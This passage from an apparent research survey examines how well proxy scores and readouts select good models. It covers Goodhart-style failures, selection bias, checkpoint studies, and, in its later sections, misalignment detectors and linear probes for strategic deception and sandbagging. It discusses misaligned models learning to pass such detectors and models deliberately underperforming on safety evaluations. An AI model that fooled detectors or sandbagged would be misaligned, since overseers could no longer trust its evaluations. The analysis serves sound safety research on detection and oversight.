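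If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, as late checkpoints of one run might, $r$ falls to 0.24. The winner then appears 4.6 points better than the pool and is really 0.3 points better. (Candidates that answer the same questions share part of the noise, so the true picture would be somewhat less bleak.)

In these examples, adding candidates never lowers the expected quality of the winner, because the relation between score and quality stays the same. But a search that keeps adjusting its candidates to improve the score can make the winner worse. Cawley and Talbot (2010) demonstrated this in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, using small classifiers on artificial data, where they could calculate the true error. They drew 1,000 training sets of 64 examples each. For each set, they tuned the classifier's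 hyper-parameters (settings that ordinary training doesn't adjust) to minimise the error under four-fold cross-validation. This method trains on three quarters of the data, tests on the remaining quarter, and repeats until each quarter has been used for testing.

Averaged over the 1,000 sets, the cross-validation error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. The search first found settings that were better in general, then settings that fit chance features of the particular sample.

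Cawley and Talbot then compared two versions of a classifier on 13 standard datasets. The simpler version has one scale parameter for all input features, and the flexible version has one for each feature. The flexible version can always reproduce the simpler one's behavior, so with perfect selection it could never do worse. But the simpler version had a significantly lower test error on most of the datasets, and the flexible version was significantly better on only one. The flexible version had more settings to adjust, which gave the search more ways to fit the noise. On a heart disease dataset, it had the better cross-validation score (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but a test error of 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simpler version.

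These datasets are small by current standards, and the scores aren't readouts from neural networks. But Cawley and Talbot argue that the problem affects any criterion optimised over a finite sample, which would include a gradient norm computed on 64 images. They expect it to be worst when there are few data and many settings to tune. A developer who uses a readout can reduce the problem by choosing the layer, the inputs and any smoothing in advance.

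Cawley and Talbot also conclude that low variance is at least as important as unbiasedness in a selection score. If every candidate's score is ten points too high, the same model is still selected. A larger sample reduces the variance, but a readout also has errors that more data won't remove, because it measures something other than quality. As the sample grows, $r$ therefore rises towards a ceiling that may be well below 1.

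This kind of over-fitting doesn't usually ruin the choice. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a large reanalysis of published tuning results, found that the selected configuration generalised worse than the default or the first one tried in about 10% of cases.

### Errors with heavy tails

Under a normal distribution, very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when they are more common. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Most of the paper is about training a language model against a flawed reward, but two of its theorems apply to selection.

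The score is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is an error that is independent of $V$. The question is what happens to the average quality of candidates with a score of at least $t$ as $t$ grows without limit. The negative result has three further conditions:

- $V$ has a finite mean.
- $X$ is subexponential, which means that $\Pr(X_1 + X_2 > x)/\Pr(X > x)$ tends to 2 as $x$ grows, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two independent errors. In other words, when the sum of two errors is huge, the reason is nearly always that one of them is huge. Power laws and the lognormal distribution have this property.
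- Large values of $V$ are much rarer than large values of $X$. Precisely, $t^p \Pr(V > t)/\Pr(X > t)$ tends to 0 for some $p > 1$.

Under these conditions,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid X + V \ge t] = E[V].$$

In the limit, the selected candidates are no better than random ones. The companion theorem covers errors $X$ with light tails, where $\Pr(X > t+1)/\Pr(X > t)$ tends to 0 as $t$ grows, as with the normal distribution. If the quality $V$ has no upper bound, the average quality of the selected candidates then grows without limit.

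The difference depends on which combination of quality and error is the most likely way to reach a very high score. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier essay by Thomas and Kwa, notes that a normal variable already at least 4 standard deviations above its mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least 5 above it. When quality and error both have such thin tails, an extreme value of either is so improbable that high scores tend to combine fairly high quality with a fairly large error. When the error is heavy-tailed, a huge error is not much less likely than a large one, and the highest scores come from enormous errors on candidates of ordinary quality. In the essay's worked example, average quality first rises as the threshold goes up, then falls back towards its starting value.

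Thomas and Kwa list two strong assumptions in their model: that optimising a score resembles filtering for high scores, and that error is independent of quality. The first is doubtful for training, but it holds almost exactly when we choose among finished models, because we are then filtering them by score.

A real pool is finite, so it never reaches the limit. Kwa and colleagues note that a distribution over a finite set is bounded and so can't be heavy-tailed in the technical sense, though it can behave as if it were. To illustrate the effect of a heavy tail at realistic pool sizes, suppose the readout has a correlation of 0.7 with quality, except that each candidate has a 1% chance of a fault that gives it an enormous score whatever its quality. The expected gain is still $0.7\,\sigma e_K$ if the pool contains no faulty candidate, but if it contains one, the rule selects it and the expected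 gain is zero.

| Pool size | Gain without faults | Chance of no fault in the pool | Expected gain with faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.08$\sigma$ | 90% | 0.97$\sigma$ |
| 25 | 1.38$\sigma$ | 78% | 1.07$\sigma$ |
| 48 | 1.56$\sigma$ | 62% | 0.96$\sigma$ |
| 100 | 1.76$\sigma$ | 37% | 0.64$\sigma$ |
| 200 | 1.92$\sigma$ | 13% | 0.26$\sigma$ |

The gain peaks at around 25 candidates, and enlarging the pool further makes the selected model worse. A developer with 48 candidates would also find it hard to learn about the tail in advance, because 62% of such pools contain no fault. The remedy in this mathematical model is to inspect any candidate that scores far above all the others before keeping it.

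With independent errors, selection does no worse in the limit than a random pick. Errors that depend on quality are harder to bound. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality has a standard normal distribution. Middling candidates, those within one standard deviation of the average, have normal errors with variance 4, and the others have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet nearly all the very high scores belong to middling candidates, because only they can get a large positive error. The paper gives the limit of average quality as 0. It appears to be 1, since the better middling candidates keep a slight advantage, but either way, harder selection stops producing better models. In a pool of 48, the winner's quality would average about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.0 if every candidate had normal errors with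 variance 4.

A commenter on the essay objects that error and quality are unlikely to be independent in most cases people worry about, because a proxy tends to work in the conditions that suggested it and fail elsewhere. The objection seems right for readouts. A network that has collapsed, or that processes its inputs in an unusual way, may have a large error because of what is wrong with it, so that error rises as quality falls.

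### Testing for misalignment after training

In AI safety the property of interest is often binary, such as whether a model is aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims its developers intended. A readout could serve as a detector of misalignment. Developers could add the detector to the training loss, so that training penalises models that fail, or use it only to accept or reject finished models. Some AI safety researchers argue that these two uses are fundamentally different, and that using the detector only on finished models is a good idea even if training against it is hopeless.

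The argument assumes a list of training methods, each with an independent 10% chance of producing an aligned model, and a detector that passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. It also assumes that a small change to the weights of a misaligned model that fails would make it pass. If training penalises failure, it will probably make that small change. The model will then pass, but its chance of being aligned will still be about 10%.

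Suppose instead that the developers train a model by a method drawn at random from the list, test it once at the end, discard it if it fails, and try again until one passes. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the accepted model is aligned:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = 1 .$$

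Even odds are a probability of 50%. The models were produced without using the detector, so it is as accurate on them as it was before. That accuracy limits how much selection can help, because one test can't improve the odds by more than the likelihood ratio, the first factor on the right. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, the odds after selection are $2 \times 1/99$, a probability of about 2%. Several detectors would help if their mistakes were independent. Two such detectors, each as accurate as the one in the first example, would raise the probability that an accepted model is aligned from 10% to 90%, but would take about 11 training runs per accepted model instead of between 5 and 6.

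One objection is that training methods don't succeed or fail independently, because the same community invents them and they share the same data and the same gaps in understanding. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every method works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes at the first attempt is still aligned with probability 50%. But a failed attempt is now evidence that no method works, so a model that passes at the second attempt is aligned with probability 10%, and at the third with probability 1.2%. Developers who kept trying until a model passed would end up with an aligned model 10% of the time, the same as without testing. The correlation between real methods is presumably weaker, but a pass after several failures still deserves less trust than a pass at the first attempt.

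Developers also choose each new training method based on which earlier models scored well, rather than at random, and they often aim for the highest score they can get instead of stopping at the first model that passes. This makes the procedure more like training on the detector. Defenders of the argument accept this but reply that, in practice, over-fitting to validation data is much milder than over-fitting to training data. Cawley and Talbot's results show that it can still be substantial when the search takes many steps on a small sample. Ten full training runs give a developer far fewer chances to exploit the detector than thousands of gradient descent steps would, so selecting models with the detector still differs in degree from training on it.

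A more basic reply is that no training objective is neutral. Ordinary training data and human feedback already reward behaviour that goes along with alignment, and a detector may respond to some of the same behaviour. Some misaligned models may then have learned to pass without anyone training on the detector. The choice of training process affects both factors in Bayes' rule, the prior share of aligned models and the likelihood ratio of the test. Training on the detector may weaken it as a test and also make aligned models more common. Suppose it makes every model pass, so that the likelihood ratio drops from 9 to 1. Training on the detector then gives the better result only if it raises the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%. Such a large increase seems unlikely if the detector is easy to fool, but it might happen if training on the detector shapes the model early, before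 the model can fool it.

The best choice also depends on the developer's budget. Only 18% of models pass in the original example, so a developer with the budget for only two training runs has a 67% chance of seeing both fail. It might then be sensible to use the failures to learn which methods are bad, or to accept a somewhat less accurate detector in exchange for a better first attempt. People agree on the Bayes calculation but disagree about how much training on a detector improves the models and how much it damages the detector, and only experiments can settle that.

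### Conditions for a hard failure

A hard failure of selection becomes likely under any of these conditions:

- The correlation between readout and quality disappears or reverses on the new data. The expected gain $r\sigma e_K$ is then zero or negative, however high $r$ was on familiar data.
- Degenerate candidates score best. A readout that rewards small activations, for instance, gives its best score to a network whose activations have collapsed to almost zero, as happened to Nagarsekar and colleagues.
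- Many candidates tie at the top, or their scores are so close to the maximum that only noise separates them. The pick is then an average member of the tied group, and if the whole pool is tied it is a random pick.
- The readout's errors have heavy tails, so that the highest score in a large pool probably belongs to a candidate with an enormous error.
- Training or earlier selection has already optimised the pool on the same readout. If this shrinks the spread of readouts to a fifth and leaves the regression line unchanged, the expected gain at $r = 0.7$ and $K = 48$ falls from 1.56$\sigma$ to 0.31$\sigma$, with $\sigma$ still the original spread of quality. If training has also taught the models to score well without being better, even that remainder may vanish.

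Even a perfect readout gives the same result when the candidates are about equally good, since the expected gain is close to zero whenever $\sigma$ is. The gap between the oracle pick and the random pick shows whether a better model existed, but noise can inflate it. If 48 models were all equally good, and each accuracy had an independent standard error of 2 points, the best of them would still appear 4.5 points better than the average. It is safer to split the held-out data, as Kutsyk and Zieliński split their prompts, find the best candidate on one half, and measure its lead over the pool on the other. If the lead persists, the pool contained a better model that the readout failed to select. If it disappears, either the candidates are about equally good or the held-out sample is too small to tell them apart.

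## Experiments in which the selected model failed on new data

Nagarsekar and colleagues tested whether readouts can replace validation for selecting models when the validation data no longer resemble the final test data. Biologists often face this problem, for instance when they apply a model trained on known families of compounds to a new family. The readout based on activations did well mainly on tasks where validation also worked, although the researchers had expected readouts to help most where validation failed. On one protein task, both readouts selected networks that ranked the test proteins slightly worse than an average network from the pool.

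### The two readouts

Both readouts come from the idea that a network generalises better if its training loss is flat, meaning that the loss rises only slowly as one moves the weights away from their trained values. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, describes this curvature. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the steepest direction, and the researchers used it as one readout. The other, which they call the proxy, is cheaper because it needs only the activations:

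$$P = \max_{B} \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\lVert A_{\ell,B} \rVert_F^2}{|B|\, w_\ell}$$

$A_{\ell,B}$ holds the activations of hidden layer $\ell$ on a batch $B$ of 64 training examples, $w_\ell$ is the number of units in that layer, and $L$ is the number of hidden layers. The fraction is the average squared activation per unit. $P$ is the largest value, across batches, of this fraction averaged over the layers. For both readouts, the rule is to keep the network with the lowest value.

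The proxy's link to curvature runs through the last layer. If that layer is linear, has one output and is trained on squared error, the Hessian with respect to its weights is

$$H = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i a_i^{\top},$$

where $a_i$ is the vector of activations entering the layer for example $i$, and $m$ is the number of training examples. Let $R$ be the largest batch average of $\lVert a_i \rVert^2$. Then

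$$\frac{R}{m} \le \lVert H \rVert_F \le R .$$

Small activations therefore guarantee low curvature in the last layer. But the upper and lower limits on that curvature differ by a factor of $m$, the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, a network with $R = 2$ can have a curvature from 0.002 to 2, and one with $R = 1$ can have a curvature from 0.001 to 1, so the inequality doesn't determine which is flatter. The proxy also divides by the width of each layer and averages over layers, and the proof doesn't cover either step. The researchers point out that a bound that holds for every network doesn't necessarily rank networks correctly.

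### Where validation kept its ranking

The study covers eight tasks. In five, the networks predict a property of small molecules, either permeability (the Caco2 data) or lipophilicity, which is how readily a compound dissolves in fat. Some of these tasks split the molecules at random, and others test on molecules whose core structures, or scaffolds, don't occur in training. Two tasks, Amylase and Hydrophobic Core, concern protein variants. The last, GDSC2, concerns how cancer cells respond to drugs that the networks haven't seen.

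For each task, the researchers trained 20 or 30 pools of 48 plain feed-forward networks and applied every selection rule to each pool. The rank transfer of validation loss was between 0.44 and 0.77 on the molecular tasks, 0.19 on drug response, 0.01 on Amylase and −0.10 on Hydrophobic Core.

The researchers found it hard to make validation fail deliberately. In one lipophilicity task, they took validation molecules from the same scaffolds as the training molecules and test molecules from new ones, expecting the ranking to change, but the rank transfer was still 0.72. For the drug task, they put more of the examples that were difficult for all networks in the test set. Rank transfer rose from 0.19 to 0.83 and 0.71 in two replications. Roughly the same examples were difficult for every network, so the harder test set lowered all their scores by a similar amount.

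The next table shows the share of the possible gain that each rule achieved, calculated from the study's median squared errors. A random pick scores 0% and the oracle pick scores 100%. The table excludes networks that had largely collapsed, and this exclusion matters mostly for Amylase.

| Task | Rank transfer of validation loss | Gain captured by validation | By the proxy | By $\lambda_{\max}$ |
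| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five molecular tasks | 0.44 to 0.77 | 55% to 69% | 50% to 73% | 11% to 31% |
| Drug response | 0.19 | 33% | 6% | 39% |
| Amylase | 0.01 | −6% | 38% | 13% |
| Hydrophobic Core | −0.10 | 5% | 10% | −93% |

On the molecular tasks, validation captured about as much as the expected-gain formula predicts for correlations of this size, and the proxy did about as well. A developer with no usable validation set might reasonably use the proxy on these tasks. On the other three tasks, neither readout reliably replaced validation. Neither the 39% for drug response nor the 38% for Amylase differs significantly from validation's result after correction for multiple comparisons. Errors on the drug task also varied far more between replications than between rules.

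The researchers then made the shift gradually more severe on artificial splits of the molecular data. The model selected by the proxy had a lower error than the one selected by validation in seven of ten conditions, but there was no level of severity beyond which it was always better. Rank transfer never fell below 0.40 in these conditions, so none was as bad as the protein tasks.

### Hydrophobic Core: the test favoured less restrained networks

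In Hydrophobic Core, the networks were trained on protein variants of below-median fitness and then predicted the fitness of the rest. The task is scored by NDCG, which is higher when the fittest variants are near the top of a network's ranking. A random pick scored 0.909 on average, the proxy's pick 0.904 and the $\lambda_{\max}$ pick 0.896.

These differences are small, and the p-values of 0.016 and 0.022 are not corrected for the number of comparisons. On squared error, only the $\lambda_{\max}$ pick did worse than a random pick, with a median of 25.3 against 23.0 for the random pick and 22.8 for the proxy's pick. Selection by $\lambda_{\max}$ was therefore a hard failure on both measures, but the evidence against the proxy is weak. Better networks were available, since the best in each pool had a median error of 20.6, but even these extrapolated badly. Squared errors are in units of the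 training labels' variance, so the best network's typical error was about 4.5 standard deviations.

The networks' settings suggest why selection failed. Compared with the network selected by validation, the best one typically had twice the learning rate, four times the width, and less dropout and weight decay, which both limit how closely a network fits its training data. Limiting the fit probably helps a network predict low-fitness variants like those in training but makes it harder to predict fitness values far above theirs. The validation variants also had low fitness, so the validation scores did not reflect this disadvantage.

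The same change reversed the relationship between curvature and test error. Among networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, $\lambda_{\max}$ had a rank correlation of −0.76 with test error, so sharper networks tended to do better and the rule of keeping the flattest network favoured those with higher error. On the lipophilicity task with mismatched scaffolds, the correlation was −0.05. Reversing the rule would have worked on Hydrophobic Core, but a developer would need labelled high-fitness variants to know that.

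Selecting by the proxy and validation together led to a higher median error than using either score alone or picking at random. The researchers ranked the networks by each score and kept the one with the lowest sum of ranks, which had a median error of 23.5. Perhaps the networks that did well on both scores were the most restrained. Trying 48 networks instead of 8 improved the selected model on tasks where validation kept its ranking, but not here.

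Selecting the network with the fewest parameters was meant only as a simple baseline, but it beat validation, with a median error of 22.1. Nagarsekar and colleagues argue that this rule leaves the learning rate, dropout and weight decay to chance, and that the chance values were closer to the best ones than those selected by validation. That can't be the whole explanation, because picking a network at random also leaves these settings to chance and did worse. A few very bad networks may have raised the pool's average error.

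### Amylase: the proxy selected collapsed networks

On Amylase, the proxy seemed to succeed, although 99.8% of the hidden units were dead in the typical network it selected. In the full pools, which included collapsed networks, the network it selected had a lower squared error than the one selected by validation in all 20 replications, by a median of 1.39.

A hidden unit in these networks outputs zero whenever its input is negative. The unit is dead if this happens on every example. When almost all units are dead, the network gives nearly the same output for every protein, which training has set close to the average training label.

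Such a network gets an excellent score on both readouts. Its activations are almost zero, so the proxy is too. Its $\lambda_{\max}$ is close to the lowest value that any network can have, which follows from the constant $b$ that the final layer adds to every prediction:

$$\frac{\partial^2}{\partial b^2}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(f(x_i) + b - y_i\big)^2 = 2 .$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the rest of the prediction for example $i$. The largest eigenvalue can't be smaller than any entry on the Hessian's diagonal, so $\lambda_{\max}$ is at least 2. Across all tasks, networks with constant predictions had a median $\lambda_{\max}$ of 2.14, compared with 16.3 for the others. About a quarter of the Amylase networks made constant predictions. The proxy selected one of these constant networks in 80% of replications, and $\lambda_{\max}$ did so in every replication.

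These picks had squared error close to the best in the pool, but most of them couldn't rank the variants, which a protein engineer needs to do when deciding which ones to make. Their median error was 1.145, the same as always guessing the training average, while the best network in the pool had 1.13 and the one picked by validation had 2.54. The other networks had learned patterns that made their predictions worse on the test variants. In 14 of the 20 replications, the selected network predicted the same value for every variant, so the rank correlation between its predictions and measured fitness was undefined.

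Removing only the constant networks didn't solve the problem, because the proxy then selected networks with 96% of their units dead. When the researchers excluded every network with more than half its units dead, a median of 11 of the 48 networks remained and the proxy's advantage shrank to 0.36, which was not significant. They devised this filter after seeing the result. But counting dead units requires only training examples, so a developer could do it before trusting any readout that rewards low activity.

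### Predicting the gap without predicting the error

On the molecular tasks, the proxy did carry information about generalisation. After adjusting for learning rate, width and depth, it had a rank correlation of 0.16 to 0.35 with the generalisation gap. Yet a small gap doesn't guarantee a low loss on new data, and a short calculation shows when this ruins selection. If $T$ is the training loss and $G$ the gap, the loss on new data is their sum, and across the pool

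$$\text{Cov}(G,\, T + G) = \text{Var}(G) + \text{Cov}(T, G).$$

The covariance between the training loss $T$ and the gap $G$ is often negative, because networks that fit the training data closely have a low $T$ and a large $G$. If its magnitude exceeds the variance of $G$, networks with smaller gaps tend to have higher losses on new data. Suppose $T$ has a standard deviation of 0.10, $G$ has a standard deviation of 0.05, and their correlation is −0.6. The covariance is then −0.003 and the variance of $G$ is 0.0025, so the correlation between the gap and the loss on new data is about −0.12. Even with a readout that measured every gap perfectly, choosing the network with the smallest gap would, on average, give a slightly worse network than choosing at random.

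In four further tests without a validation set, Nagarsekar and colleagues combined the proxy with training loss by ranking the networks on each and selecting the one with the lowest sum of ranks. This method gave a lower median error than selecting by training loss alone in all four tests, and a lower one than picking at random in three. They didn't test these differences for significance, and on Hydrophobic Core the improvement over training loss was only from 22.87 to 22.84. The proxy's adjusted correlation with the gap had the wrong sign there (−0.30).

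The proxy also appears to measure something other than curvature. On Hydrophobic Core, its rank correlation with $\lambda_{\max}$ was −0.55, but shrank to −0.14 after adjustment for learning rate, width and depth. A higher learning rate raises the proxy and lowers $\lambda_{\max}$, so each readout partly reflects how the developer trained the network.

### What carries over to trained probes

Both readouts are based on a general theory that small or flat is good, whereas a trained probe learns from labelled examples. The results therefore don't show how often selection with a probe fails.

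The change of ranking on Hydrophobic Core should matter for any readout, though, because the candidates' relative performance changed regardless of the score used to select them. If a different kind of network does best on the new data, a score fitted to the old data can remain accurate on it and still select the wrong model. Collapse affects probes differently. If the activations $h$ are near zero, a fixed linear probe outputs $w \cdot h + b \approx b$ for every input, so a collapsed checkpoint's rank depends on $b$. A probe trained afresh on that checkpoint would have almost no signal to use, so its low accuracy would usually reveal the problem.

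These networks also had no normalisation layers, which rescale activations and make dead units less common. Large language models have such layers, so this form of collapse is probably rarer in them. Nagarsekar and colleagues limit their conclusions to the small networks and fixed input features they used, and make no claim about pretrained models.

### How much of a selected score survives

Part of the drop in a selected model's score on new data is unrelated to the use of readouts. Two studies that selected checkpoints by their actual performance show how far the best checkpoint's score can still fall on other data.

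Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, trained networks to recognise people's emotions during film clips from EEG, the electrical activity recorded at the scalp. They saved a checkpoint after each of 80 passes through the training data, and divided the clips for selection into two pools, $A$ and $B$. Write $h_A$ for the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on pool $A$, and $a_B(h_A)$ for that checkpoint's accuracy on pool $B$. They compared

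$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\{a_A(h_A) + a_B(h_B)\}, \qquad C = \tfrac{1}{2}\{a_B(h_A) + a_A(h_B)\}.$$

$S$ is the score on the clips used for selection, and $C$ is the score on the other clips. $S$ can never be lower than $C$, because each checkpoint in $S$ is selected for being the best on its own pool. The useful comparison is how much each score rises when the checkpoint is chosen from all 80 instead of from five.

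| Data | Model | Rise in $S$ (points) | Rise in $C$ (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEED, same session | Graph network | 6.24 | −1.24 |
| SEED, same session | Plain network | 1.96 | −0.16 |
| SEED, new session | Graph network | 8.06 | 4.47 |
| SEED, new session | Plain network | 5.14 | 4.20 |
| SEED-IV, new session | Graph network | 7.95 | 4.27 |
| SEED-IV, new session | Plain network | 6.21 | 2.20 |
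| SEED-V, new session | Graph network | 9.08 | 2.75 |
| SEED-V, new session | Plain network | 4.67 | 0.23 |

When training and selection used the same recording session, none of the improvement carried over to the other clips. Each pool then held only three clips, one for each emotion, so a checkpoint could be selected just for doing well on those three. The apparent drops in score on the other clips are small enough to be chance. The graph network's drop also nearly disappeared when the researchers left out the first 15 checkpoints. Its selected score still rose by 4.58 points, and its score on the other clips changed by −0.07.

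The graph network kept 30% to 56% of its gain when the clips came from a new session. These pools were larger, at 5 to 12 clips, and the checkpoints may have differed more in real quality on an unfamiliar recording. Suo and colleagues caution that the two designs also differ in preprocessing and the amount of training data, so the change of session may not explain the difference. Keeping part of the gain required labels from the new session. When checkpoints were selected on a separate validation session instead, having more of them to choose from gave no clear improvement.

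In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, Jia (2026) compressed a model that controls a robot arm from 12 layers to 8. The smaller model was almost exactly as accurate as the original on recorded movements. In a simulator, however, it managed to put an aubergine in a basket in 0 of 72 attempts, compared with 40 for the original. A developer who accepted any model that passed the checks on recorded data would have accepted the smaller model.

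Jia then retrained the smaller model on a mixture that included the original model's successful attempts, and selected the checkpoint that succeeded most often on 12 scenes with three attempts each. That checkpoint, from step 8,000, succeeded in 24 of 36 attempts on those scenes and 18 of 36 on 12 held-out scenes. The success rates of two neighbouring checkpoints barely changed between the two sets of scenes.

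| Model | Selection scenes | Held-out scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 19/36 | 17/36 |
| Retrained, step 6,000 | 20/36 | 20/36 |
| Retrained, step 8,000 (selected) | 24/36 | 18/36 |
| Retrained, step 10,000 | 20/36 | 21/36 |

Luck could explain the whole drop. The retraining run saved 20 checkpoints. If they all had a true success rate of 20 in 36, the best would be expected to score between 5 and 6 successes above that rate by chance. Another possible cause is that the selected checkpoint specialised in the selection scenes, where Jia had recorded the extra training attempts. But the neighbouring checkpoints trained on the same recordings and showed no drop, so luck is the more likely explanation.

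The selected checkpoint did worst of the three retrained checkpoints on the held-out scenes, but differences of two or three successes are too small to count as a hard failure. The choice made little practical difference, since all three matched the original model, while the compressed model before retraining had succeeded in none of the held-out attempts. Jia chose the checkpoint before running the held-out test and reported its 18 successes rather than the neighbouring checkpoint's 21.

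### Checkpoints of language models

Selecting a checkpoint from a language model's fine-tuning run has produced the same kind of optimistic estimate. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) examined 75 completed runs, mostly on mathematics, with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. They repeatedly split the test questions in half and selected the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half. The selected checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the half used for selection and by 0.05 points on the other half.

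Selecting by validation loss, which is lower when a checkpoint assigns higher probability to the reference solutions, was worse than not selecting at all. The checkpoint with the lowest loss was on average 0.76 points less accurate than the final one. More validation data helped little. On 60 of the mathematics runs, going from 32 to about 310 examples improved selection by accuracy by 0.32 points but selection by loss by only 0.05, which could be chance. With all the validation data, selection by accuracy was 0.71 points better than selection by loss but only 0.01 points better than keeping the final checkpoint, so a selection method can look useful just because the rule it replaces is poor. Chang and colleagues saw the same pattern on 12 new runs in commonsense reasoning.

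They also tried a rule that needs no labels, which keeps the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer among all the run's checkpoints. It did slightly better than selection by accuracy on the mathematics runs, but its 0.15-point gain over the final checkpoint could also be due to chance.

Pretraining loss can also be a poor guide to which checkpoint to fine-tune. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) reports this for models pretrained on EEG recordings. Between epochs 29 and 49 of one run, the pretraining loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079, but accuracy after fine-tuning also fell, from 59.05% to 57.07%. In another run, accuracy fell by about two points as the loss decreased, with declines on 16 of 23 tasks. The same happened without fine-tuning in a third run, where the loss fell from 8.322 to 7.949 while the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the frozen features fell from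 52.98% to 51.71%.

Much of the confidence in language models' pretraining loss comes from comparing models of different sizes. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) points out that perplexity, which is derived from the loss, correlates well with performance across sizes, but that its value for comparing models of the same size is unclear.

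*Before They Can Solve* (2026) fine-tuned three base models in the same way to fix software bugs, and the models then solved 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% of a set of test problems. Three measures taken before fine-tuning all ranked the models in the right order. This is encouraging, but a single uninformative measure would have a one-in-six chance of doing the same, because three models can come in only six orders. The models were also far apart in quality, unlike neighbouring checkpoints of one run.

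Checkpoints with nearly equal scores can diverge after further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), researchers made six copies of one partly trained language model and trained each on different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After identical fine-tuning, the six were within about one point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability. They then reached very different results after further identical training, either on human-style preferences or by reinforcement learning. No rule based on those earlier scores could have separated them. A probe's readout might have done so if the activations already differed, but the experiment measured only behaviour.

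In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the most abrupt differences between neighbouring checkpoints. They tested checkpoints of two families of open language models on questions where following a shallow pattern gives a different answer from doing the real task. In one test, the model is given three solved subtractions and additions whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, and then has to calculate 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that continues the sequence answers 4. OLMo3 32B was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

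The same models improved smoothly on ordinary benchmarks, so a developer who watched only those would have missed the collapse. The collapse doesn't seem to be random jitter from the last few training steps. One extra training step barely changed a checkpoint's answers, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints along the curve reduced the swings but didn't remove them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity, and that the latest training data determine which one dominates.

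The switches also happened at different times on different tasks. In a test that reversed the usual labels, the correlation across checkpoints between sentiment and topic classification was below 0.1, and between two sets of film reviews it was only 0.43. A checkpoint selected for doing well on one such test could easily do badly on another. The researchers found two checkpoints that were consistently good or bad across their tests, at 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens. After further training on mathematics, the 4.5-trillion-token checkpoint did much better on science questions. After general training, it was also more resistant to attacks in which someone writes the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue. It also beat the final pretraining checkpoint. Selection by behaviour succeeded here, though the evidence is a comparison of a few checkpoints from one model.

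Readouts from activations and gradients did less well. Wen and colleagues calculated several measures of how complex a model's internal solution is, and correlated each with generalisation across checkpoints. Taking the best layer for each measure gave average correlations of 0.45 to 0.54, but random numbers gave 0.40 under the same procedure. Searching over layers makes such a figure easy to reach by chance. For example, with 40 checkpoints and 64 layers (invented numbers), a single random correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.16, and the highest of 64 would be about 0.37.

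Some of the measures correlated with generalisation at 0.7 to 0.9 on particular datasets and not at all on others. The sign of the correlation also varied. A high activation rank, meaning that the activations spread over many directions, went with good generalisation in some layers and bad generalisation in others. Even within one layer, checkpoints that generalised well could have either a high or a low rank.

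## Whether a probe's score can be compared between checkpoints and datasets

Ranking checkpoints by a probe's score assumes that the same score means the same thing for every checkpoint. This assumption can fail on new data, because the probe may have learned some feature of its training examples that other text lacks. It can also fail after further training, which changes the activations that the probe reads. Refitting the probe to every checkpoint avoids the second problem, but it may hide real differences between checkpoints or create false ones.

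### Deception probes on other datasets

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports encouraging results for probes on new data. The researchers trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using either contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, or responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation). The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this insufficient as a robust defence.

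In 2026 another researcher ran a similar test on five smaller open models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and got much worse results. The test used Apollo's three datasets: role-playing (287 dialogues), insider trading (171) and sandbagging (932). For each model, the researcher trained one probe per dataset and tested it on the other two, for 30 transfers in total. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset. Across the 30 transfers, the mean was 0.468.

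That average combines two results. Probes trained on role-playing had an AUROC of 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging, so in all five models they usually gave honest responses higher deception scores than sandbagging responses. The other 25 transfers averaged about 0.52, close to chance. Reversing the sign of the role-playing probes would have raised their AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a developer would need labelled sandbagging examples to know that the sign was wrong.

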